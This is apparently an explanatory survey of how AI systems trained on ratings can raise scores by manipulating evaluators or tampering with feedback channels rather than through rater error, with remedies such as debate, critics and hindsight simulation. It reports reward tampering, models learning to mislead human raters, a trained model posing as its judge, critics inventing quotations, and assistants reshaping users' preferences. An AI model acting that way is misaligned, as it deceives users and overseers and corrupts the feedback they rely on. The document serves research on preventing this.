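# Feedback schemes designed against evaluator manipulation rather than evaluator error

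## Two ways a rating can mislead: error and influence

Many AI systems learn from ratings. An evaluator, or rater, judges what the system produces, and training then makes the well-rated behaviour more common. The evaluator may be a single user, a team of paid annotators or another AI model. In every case the designers want good work but have only the score to go by, and it can be high for reasons other than the quality of the work.

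A rating can mislead because the evaluator made a mistake, or because the system raised its score by changing either the evaluator or the software that carries the evaluator's verdict, without improving the work. Scalable oversight, which includes methods such as critique and debate, addresses mistakes by helping raters judge work that they could not judge well unaided. Another family of training schemes tries to remove the system's incentive to change the evaluator. It includes approval-directed agents, decoupled approval, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), and evaluation by the preferences that users held before the system could affect them. The two families are easy to confuse because both are meant to improve feedback, but even eliminating every mistake can leave the system with the same incentive to change the evaluator.

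### From ratings to behaviour

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated personal assistant meant to be useful to its user. The designers regularly ask the user how satisfied they are, and train the assistant to maximize the expected rating. Suppose this assistant books trips, drafts letters and gives advice, and the user occasionally scores some of this work.

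The assistant's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the probability of each possible reply to a prompt. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to raise, here the user's score. In reinforcement learning, the assistant acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded actions more probable. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

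No user will answer that many questions. Designers therefore usually train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from a stock of past ratings to predict the rating of a new output. The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), tunes the policy against those predictions. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give its objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

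$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply from the policy $\pi$, and $r$ is the predicted rating. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (normally the model before this stage of training), and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind that Meta built on the reactions of ordinary users. Users of the company's chatbot can leave a heart on a message, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The team assembled a million examples, oversampling so that a tenth of them had a heart, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability of one. The policy then produced four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training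 moved the policy towards the best. Training also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline.

Training also has an *optimization horizon*, the stretch of future reward for which an action gets credit. With a horizon of one step, Monday's action gets credit only for Monday's rating, and the training is called *myopic*. With a horizon of a week, Monday's action also gets credit for any rise it helped cause in the following days' ratings.

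### Splitting the gap between rating and value

Let $V(a)$ be the true value of an action $a$ to the user, and $R_\theta(a)$ the rating it receives from an evaluator in state $\theta$. The notation follows Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for whom $\theta$ is a person's cognitive state: preferences, beliefs, emotions and whatever else affects how that person evaluates an action. It is convenient to let $\theta$ also cover the channel, meaning the buttons, software and logs through which a rating travels. Finally, let $\theta_0$ be the state the evaluator would have been in without the system's influence. Then

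$$R_\theta(a) - V(a) \;=\; \underbrace{R_{\theta_0}(a) - V(a)}_{\text{rater error}} \;+\; \underbrace{R_\theta(a) - R_{\theta_0}(a)}_{\text{influence}}$$

This split is an aid to explanation. No training system computes it, and designers can observe only the final rating, not $V$ or $R_{\theta_0}$. Wang and colleagues use a single quantity, the "proxy gap" between the true objective and the reward used in training, which covers wordiness, flattery and tampering with the evaluator. That is reasonable for a survey of everything that can go wrong with a reward, but it obscures which remedy would help.

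Following Carroll and colleagues, $\theta_0$ is the state the evaluator would have reached had the system done nothing. People change their minds anyway, and a baseline fixed on the first day would attribute all of that change to the system. "Nothing" can be defined in several ways. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that for a recommender system it could mean a random feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all. The baseline for an assistant also has to be chosen, and the size of the influence term depends on that choice.

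Suppose a user asks for a holiday plan and the assistant can offer three. Plan A is a sound trip that looks a little modest, so the user slightly underrates it. Plan B is a middling trip presented with flattery and remarks about how hard it is to find anything this year, which lower the user's standards. Plan C looks splendid but includes a connection too short to make, which the user does not notice.

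| Plan | Value | Rater error | Influence | Rating | Rating with no error | Rating with no influence | Rating with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 | **6** | 5 | **6** |
| B | 4 | 0 | +3 | **7** | **7** | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | +4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | **6** | 2 |

Training on these ratings picks B. If the user judged trips perfectly, recognizing both the bad connection in C and the merits of A, training would still pick B, by 7 to 6, so error is not what put B on top. If all influence were removed but the errors stayed, training would pick C, and the user would get a trip worth 2 instead of one worth 4. Training would pick A only if both error and influence were removed.

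Once the errors are gone, B beats A whenever influence adds more than 2 points to B's rating, because A is really the better plan by 2 points. If the flattery had added only one point, better judgement would have been enough to rank A above B. Only differences between plans affect the ranking, so a user who became equally more generous to all three would leave their order unchanged.

Scattered rating errors also tend to cancel out over many ratings, while a model can learn a consistent bias during training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) treats sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they like to hear, as the typical example of systematic error.

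Real ratings do not show how much of the score comes from error and how much from influence. In Meta's test, the most heavily optimized model became more cheerful, its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Han and colleagues traced the increase in "bye" to their training data, in which messages containing the word were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users tend to leave hearts as they end a conversation. Some of the extra hearts may reflect replies that people valued more. Others may be a kind of error, in which users left a heart as a friendly goodbye to the whole conversation and it was counted in training as praise for the last message. A warm tone may also have improved users' moods and made them more willing to give hearts, which would be influence. The test counted hearts, so it cannot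 show how many came from each cause.

The reward model adds another gap, between the rating it predicts and the rating a person would give. The three-plan example ignores this gap by assuming that the prediction is perfect.

### Three routes to the evaluator

Influence can reach a rating through the channel, through the evaluator's beliefs or through the evaluator's preferences.

Tampering is influence on the channel, the physical or software path that feedback takes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates the intended reward from the observed reward, which is the number the system receives, and reserves "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces this number. Merely exploiting a badly written reward function does not count. An assistant with access to its own rating log, for example,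 could raise every entry. In a milder version, an assistant that controls notifications could request a score only after something has gone well.

Uesato and colleagues studied direct reward tampering in simulation. Their agent moves about a 3D room collecting apples, and the room stores the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent corrupted its reward in 78% of episodes. It averaged 1.0 units of true reward, compared with 14.8 for an agent that received its true reward directly. The setting is artificial, but nobody had told the agent about the blocks or their purpose.

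*Beliefs.* The user scores a holiday plan by what they believe about it and the alternatives, so the score may rise if the assistant leaves out cheaper hotels or states a guess confidently. True statements can also be used to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

*Preferences.* Uesato and colleagues worry that the assistant could make its user easier to satisfy by encouraging a general disposition to give high ratings, or tastes that a few simple rules can describe. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained on her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health scores better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with fast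 food, and her rating can accurately report that contentment through a channel that works as designed. (Judging by pre-interaction preferences is difficult because it is unclear whether the earlier or the later Alice's preferences should decide.) Mood belongs in this category too, because it briefly changes how generously a person scores.

Which of these changes increase total reward depends on the horizon. Another character in the 2024 paper, Bob, dislikes conspiracy material and rates his first exposure to it at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Over two steps, the ratings cancel out. Over three or more, exposing him is the better policy by the sum of his own ratings. A short horizon would protect Bob, but it would not work in every case, because clickbait can earn its reward in a single step.

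### Why manipulation takes no intent

For training purposes, manipulation is influence that raises the rating without raising the value of what the evaluator rates. A system can manipulate in this sense without wanting to deceive anyone. The RLHF objective above contains a predicted rating and a penalty for drift, but no term for why a rating is high.

Early in training, the assistant's behaviour still varies more or less at random. Some replies sound surer, some requests for a score reach the user just after good news, and some runs of suggestions leave the user with simpler tastes. Training makes whatever tends to precede higher ratings more probable, and the algorithm cannot distinguish ratings that rose because the holiday was better from ratings that rose because the user became a more lenient judge. Changed tastes take longer to raise ratings, so training needs a horizon long enough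 to connect the suggestions with later scores. Repeated rounds of retraining and tuning may have the same effect, as Carroll and colleagues suggest of recommender systems with short-term objectives.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish the end a system is scored on from the means it uses to reach it. For example, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting users better or by making them more predictable. Its designers care a great deal which it does, but the accuracy score is the same for both.

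They also built a test with a very simple learner, consisting of two numbers that predict two random quantities. Both quantities average zero, so the correct predictions are 0 and 0. But if the first prediction goes above 0.5, the second quantity stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Raising the first prediction that far adds about 0.25 to the squared error but removes the error caused by the second quantity's variance. Plain gradient descent, which responds only to the present error, found the intended answer. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and at intervals overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Under some settings, the learners now raised the first prediction above 0.5 at high rates. Selection on results was enough to produce this behavior in learners that cannot plan or model anyone's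 mind.

A system can have an incentive to manipulate its evaluators without doing so. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present (the behaviour would raise the score), incentives that a learner would discover with enough training, and incentives that it actually pursues. Limited data, limited capacity or luck may keep a system from finding ways of influencing people that would raise its score, and a system with little power over people has little to gain from trying. The absence of manipulation in a weak system is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one trained in the same way won't manipulate.

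Other definitions of manipulation require more. Carroll and colleagues sort them along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), where intent means something like reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves an objective. They find no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system. But designers can change what a training set-up rewards without first settling whether the system has intent.

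### Where the split blurs

The text being evaluated is often also what changes the evaluator, though the arithmetic of the three plans treats the two as separate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage, each accompanied by the model's argument for it. After RLHF, the evaluators approved the answers more often, although the answers were barely more often correct. One could call this error, because people with only three minutes failed to see through a bad argument, or influence, because the argument changed what they believed about the passage, and the total would be the same.

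A rough test is to give the same output to an evaluator who has never dealt with the system. If the inflated rating disappears, something the system did to the first evaluator over time caused it. But the new evaluator also reads any persuasive argument in the output, so the test cannot show whether a single convincing reply inflated the rating. The routes also overlap because, as Carroll and colleagues note, there is no clean boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences. Someone who comes to think that all airlines are equally bad will probably also stop wanting a good one.

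Influence is not always harmful. A tutor that picks mathematics exercises is meant to change what its pupils believe and can do. Krueger and colleagues mention collision alerts, which are useful because drivers react to them, and changes of mind that follow from good arguments. In Plan A, the error was −1. If the assistant explains honestly why the modest trip suits the user, and the user then rates it 6, an influence of +1 cancels the error and the rating equals the value. This influence raised the trip's rating without changing the trip, so it falls outside the definition of manipulation only if the explanation counts as part of what the user rates and has value in itself. It usually does, but whether the definition applies depends on that judgement.

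Eliminating all influence is therefore the wrong goal. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat a user's beliefs and preferences as "delicate" state because it is hard to specify what they ought to be and deliberate pressure on them easily does harm. They propose training a system so that it has no incentive to steer this state, though it may affect it. For example, an assistant trained this way might still change its user's tastes as a side effect of booking good trips. That is acceptable only if such unintended changes seldom turn out badly, a condition the researchers call stability. Proving that this condition holds remains an open problem.

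## Methods that reduce rater error

Under scalable oversight, training still depends on the rater's verdict, but the rater first gets help, usually from another AI system, in catching mistakes such as the overlooked connection in holiday Plan C. Even crude help can work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which people worked on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they had done without it.

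### Critiques, debates and smaller questions

In the simplest method, one model produces an answer and a second model, the critic, lists its faults. The rater checks the alleged faults before rating the answer, and training reinforces the answer according to that rating. For Plan C, the critic would point out the short connection, and the user could look up the timetable.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic, CriticGPT, to review code that people had inserted bugs into. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on a task and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people. The bug count is stronger evidence than this preference, because CriticGPT's training included RLHF on ratings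 and may also have taught it what raters like to read.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to debate a question. The agents take turns making short statements, then a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training reinforces winning. Because the game is zero-sum, each agent gains by exposing the other's falsehoods, and the hope is that this makes honesty the best strategy. The judge only needs to follow the argument, which may be much easier than answering the question.

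The proposal draws on complexity theory, in which a judge with limited computing time who checks answers directly can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Debate would extend that judge's reach to PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, if both sides played optimally. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

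A third approach breaks the task into pieces. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, introduced, a person faces a question too large to answer alone and proceeds as follows:

1. The person picks a useful subquestion, and a copy of the current model answers it.
2. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
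3. Training teaches the model to give that final answer directly.
4. The improved model serves as the assistant in the next round, so the person and model together can answer harder questions.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a task into parts and answers it with the model's help, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The person does not score anything. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, compared with tens of millions of solved problems for the other model. Since no people took part, the test does not show whether people can split up real tasks in this way.

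Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the user trains a first agent with ordinary feedback. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second, more capable agent, perhaps by checking parts of its work. The user's ratings train a reward model, which is used to train the second agent, and the second agent then helps to evaluate a third.

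This depends on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, since one is usually easier to check than to write. But explanations can mislead, as the arguments did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

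### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers test whether help makes judges more accurate by using questions whose answers they know but hide from the judge. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser therefore scores 50%.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Only the AI debaters could read the story, but software showed the judges which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Each debater drafted 16 versions of an argument, and a language model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade.

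| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The language-model judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. In debates, the debater with the correct answer gained more from the extra skill. This suggests that persuasive skill can help the judge when the persuader has an opponent, at least if the judge can rely on verified evidence.

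*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison between debate and a single adviser to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with language models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. But in tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer unaided.

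They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how an assistant behaves. Judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the adviser's mistakes. In debate, judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice, but somewhat less accurate when the choice was right.

### Newer results with people and models

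*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with human judges. It covered 507 judgements on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who had a single adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce.

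These judges' final accuracy was far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported, but they had no verified quotations and many started with a misconception. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's post-debate answers and gave confident answers more weight.

Debate had mixed effects on language-model judges. When the researchers did not first implant a belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

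*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such differences. In the study, weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, and a critic could agree or disagree with each solution. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with a single adviser, the critic improved that score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and showed no benefit in the other two.

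In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the other two pairings. Help from a critic can make a judge less careful. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the judge in one of the unsuccessful pairings, and found that it had done its own checking in 67–82% of them when it had no critic and in 16–31% when it had one.

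Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate, so a single critique may be enough for labelling answers.

### Training against the judge

The experiments so far tested whether a judge could evaluate fixed models. Judging is harder during training, because the model can learn over thousands of attempts what the judge gets wrong. In an early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges became more accurate when debaters had trained by arguing against copies of themselves.

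Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate also protects the judge as training continues. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge whose parameters stayed fixed. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The reward $r$ was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a reward of $1-r$.

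Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, at 74.7% against 72.6%, while a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. Avoiding the decline is probably more useful than the higher peak, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

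The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players. They note that in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, debate training raised accuracy while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

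### Rating after the consequences

Raters can also make errors because they have to predict the future. A shopper who is told that a television has the right resolution may rate the advice highly and discover the mistake only when the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a separate *world model* simulates what follows. The evaluator sees that outcome before rating the conversation, and training reinforces the conversations that are rated highly with the outcome known.

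Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit the user can expect given that state and the choices they will make. In slightly simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

where $b(z)$ is what the user believes about the world and $P$ is the world model's estimate. The chatbot can raise the first quantity by making $b(z)$ too optimistic. It cannot raise the second in this way if the world model never sees the conversation. Even an inaccurate world model removes the incentive to exaggerate, because the chatbot's claims do not affect the model's errors.

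Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to give advice about shopping, restaurants and courses, using Llama-3.1-70B to simulate both the users and the outcomes. They then tested two versions of the shopping chatbot on 200 people. Each participant needed a product with a certain feature, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had that feature, rated the service again and could return their purchase.

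| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the lowest available price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. The chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so the ratings did not reveal that one was leading people into bad purchases.

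This method comes closest of those in this section to addressing influence, because it removes the reward for false optimism about outcomes. But the evaluator still knows how the conversation went, so a charming manner could still raise the rating. Rewarding outcomes is also risky where a system can affect how they are judged.

### Labelling the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* leaves the faulty ratings as they are. Each training example describes the evaluator who produced the feedback, so the model can learn how its rewards depend on the evaluator. In deployment, the prompt describes a stricter evaluator than any in the training data.

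The method's arithmetic test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to reply that the user was correct or incorrect. A formula played the evaluator, with a suggestibility $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5:

| Proposed answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

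When the user is wrong, agreeing earns more reward than correcting them if $s$ is above 1. Since $s$ averages 1 over the training range, a model without access to $s$ earns no more on average by correcting the user than by agreeing. The label provides this information as a suggestibility percentage, which ranged from 33% to 100% in training. Correcting the user earns more reward whenever the label is below about 67%. At deployment the label was 0%, which the model had never seen, though correcting the user had already earned more reward at the lower training labels.

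With the strict label, the model wrongly approved answers at a rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. A control with shuffled labels did no better than the unlabelled model, so the extra text alone does not explain the gain. But the results varied widely, and three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

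A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles. Labels raised its even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the original model's 82.0%. The method also requires someone to know how the evaluator is biased and describe it accurately, and a model may not believe a description of an imaginary evaluator.

### What the experiments measure

These studies differ in how much contact the rater had with the system, and in whether the system had trained on that rater's verdicts.

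| Study | Rater | Prior or repeated contact | System trained against that rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People and language models | The same people judged over about nine weeks | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Language models | No lasting contact | No |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People and language models | One debate per person in the debate test | No |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Language models | No lasting contact | No |
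| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Fixed language model | Throughout training, with no memory between cases | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated users, then people | One short exchange per scenario for people | Only against the simulated users |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026 | Formula | Throughout training, but a formula cannot be influenced | Yes |

None of these studies combines a human rater, repeated contact and training on that person's ratings, as a personal assistant that learns from its user would. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues saw many debates, but the debaters did not learn from their verdicts. The judge in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues faced a model that was learning to exploit it, but it judged each solution afresh, so nothing the model wrote could affect later judgments. The studies therefore do not test whether a more accurate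 judge would also be harder to manipulate over time.

The measurements also depend on knowing the correct answers. Researchers can count a judge's mistakes because they know which statement is true, whether a program works or whether a television has the required resolution. A sum has the same answer even if the judge's preferences change, but the value of a holiday depends on the traveller's preferences. If the assistant has changed those preferences, there is no agreed answer to check the rating against.

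## Why a more competent rater may still be manipulated

A competent rater gives scores close to the value of the work, but may be no harder to manipulate than a less competent one, for four reasons. Researchers usually measure competence when no system is influencing the rater. Training a system on the rater's scores favors behavior that exploits any remaining susceptibility. Some of the help that improves a rater's judgement also gives the system more to influence. And a rater whose preferences have changed can apply the new ones without error.

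### Accuracy in one state of mind

In the earlier notation, a test of competence compares $R_{\theta_0}(a)$ with $V(a)$, but how easily a rater can be influenced also depends on how the same rater scores in a different state $\theta$. Two raters can be equally accurate in $\theta_0$ even if one of them changes a score at the first objection.

This argument does not apply to a rater whose scores match the value in every state the system could bring about, so that $R_\theta(a) = V(a)$ for all of them. The scores would contain no error and the system could not influence them, so it would gain nothing from manipulation, at least while the value itself stayed fixed. But the usual tests sample a single state, and only experiments can settle whether accuracy there carries over to the others.

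Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested whether judges that give stable verdicts can still be manipulated. They showed 100 pairs of chatbot replies to two judge models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and asked which reply in each pair was better. Asking again changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. But when a follow-up message argued for the reply the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts flipped. Where human preferences were on record, 64% of the flips moved away from them. The judges always reported confidence between 70 and 100 out of 100, so their confidence did not help identify which verdicts were fragile.

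In a second version of the test, however, the message favoured one of the two replies regardless of what the judge had said. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and on balance they did not move towards the reply that the message favoured. A system that knew each verdict and argued only against the unfavourable ones could still benefit, because with only two replies, every reversal would favour it.

Both judges are now old models from the same family. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports a much broader study, in which 20 judge set-ups decided 15 legal cases that had split real appeal judges. In one experiment, each judge decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading an argument for the other side.

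| Judges | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 | 7–19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29–44% |
| The other models, including DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-32B | 70–93% |

The best evidence against the argument is that the most capable judges were far harder to sway, presumably because they had their own view to compare with what they read. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Suttle and Lillis also count DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-32B among the large models. Because cases like these have no agreed right answer, a stubborn judge would score as well as a wise one, so resistance does not prove good judgement.

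The advantage shrank when two advocates argued against each other. Each judge read one argument per side, written by models of differing skill, and Suttle and Lillis counted how often the better advocate won, whichever side it argued. A judge that ignored advocacy would have sided with the better advocate 50% of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the three strongest judge models sided with the better advocate in 66–79% of cases, and the most persuadable judge did so in just over 90%.

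The small model GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, seemed the hardest to sway in this contest. Yet it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the parties, and in 82% when it was shown only one side. It apparently could not tell a strong argument from a weak one, which can make a rater look hard to manipulate.

Earlier work was less encouraging about whether capability protects a judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 judge models on mathematical solutions that contained mistakes, with and without added sentences irrelevant to the mathematics. Every judge inflated its scores in some conditions, by up to 8%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Llama 3.1 was swayed more often at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o-mini. These models predate the strongest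 judges in the legal study by a year or more, and the two studies measured different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

Knowing a subject may protect people from manipulation less than one would expect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants faced fluent, information-dense arguments on questions of physics, logic and probability. Participants who said they were expert in a field resisted no better than others. Those with a higher "need for cognition", a disposition to enjoy effortful thinking, did resist better, and each additional standard deviation was associated with 3.9 percentage points less persuasion. Self-reported expertise is a crude measure, and a test of actual knowledge might have given a different result.

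### What training finds

A rater's average behaviour can improve while a few weaknesses survive, and training is a way of finding them. Suppose each new kind of reply has a probability $p$ of hitting on something that inflates the score. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of fooling the rater, 29 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Reaching the same 95% against a rater ten times harder to fool takes about 300 attempts, and a training run usually makes far more than that. Wang and colleagues add that optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training, where its scores are least reliable. They also describe evaluators and models adapting to each other in ways that often leave them with shared blind spots.

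GPT-4o's results in the grading study show why averages are misleading here. The added sentences lowered the scores it gave in 28 of 42 combinations of benchmark and wording. It was a fairly robust grader on average, but a system training against it would keep the 14 combinations that worked.

This arithmetic leaves out how much exploiting a weakness can raise the rating. In the holiday example, a rater with a hundred small weaknesses, none worth more than a point, would still rank Plan A above the flattering Plan B. Competence therefore helps against search if it shrinks the largest available gain, but helps much less if it only makes weaknesses rarer. The search must also reach the weakness, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model makes that harder.

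Wen and colleagues measured the effect of such a search on real people by comparing how well evaluators judged a model's output before and after RLHF. They recruited 35 experienced readers for questions about long passages and 10 engineering and computer science students for programming problems.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
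|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general-purpose reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests as reward | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Carelessness does not explain the decline. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. The decline was also not due to a few gullible individuals, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained.

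The programming task shows search most clearly. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, wrong programs often passed the tests that evaluators wrote themselves, which the model had never seen. The model had learned to pass the kind of tests people write, and its remaining errors were ones that such tests missed.

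When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often. So the flawed reward was responsible, and a flawless evaluator would have removed the incentive to mislead. The study did not compare evaluators of different ability, so it does not show how much of the damage a better but still fallible one would have prevented.

### A search across users

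Raters differ, and a model that can tell them apart can look for susceptible people as well as susceptible moments. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using small models that are now mainly of historical interest. They had other language models play the users, so they could study harmful advice without any real person receiving it.

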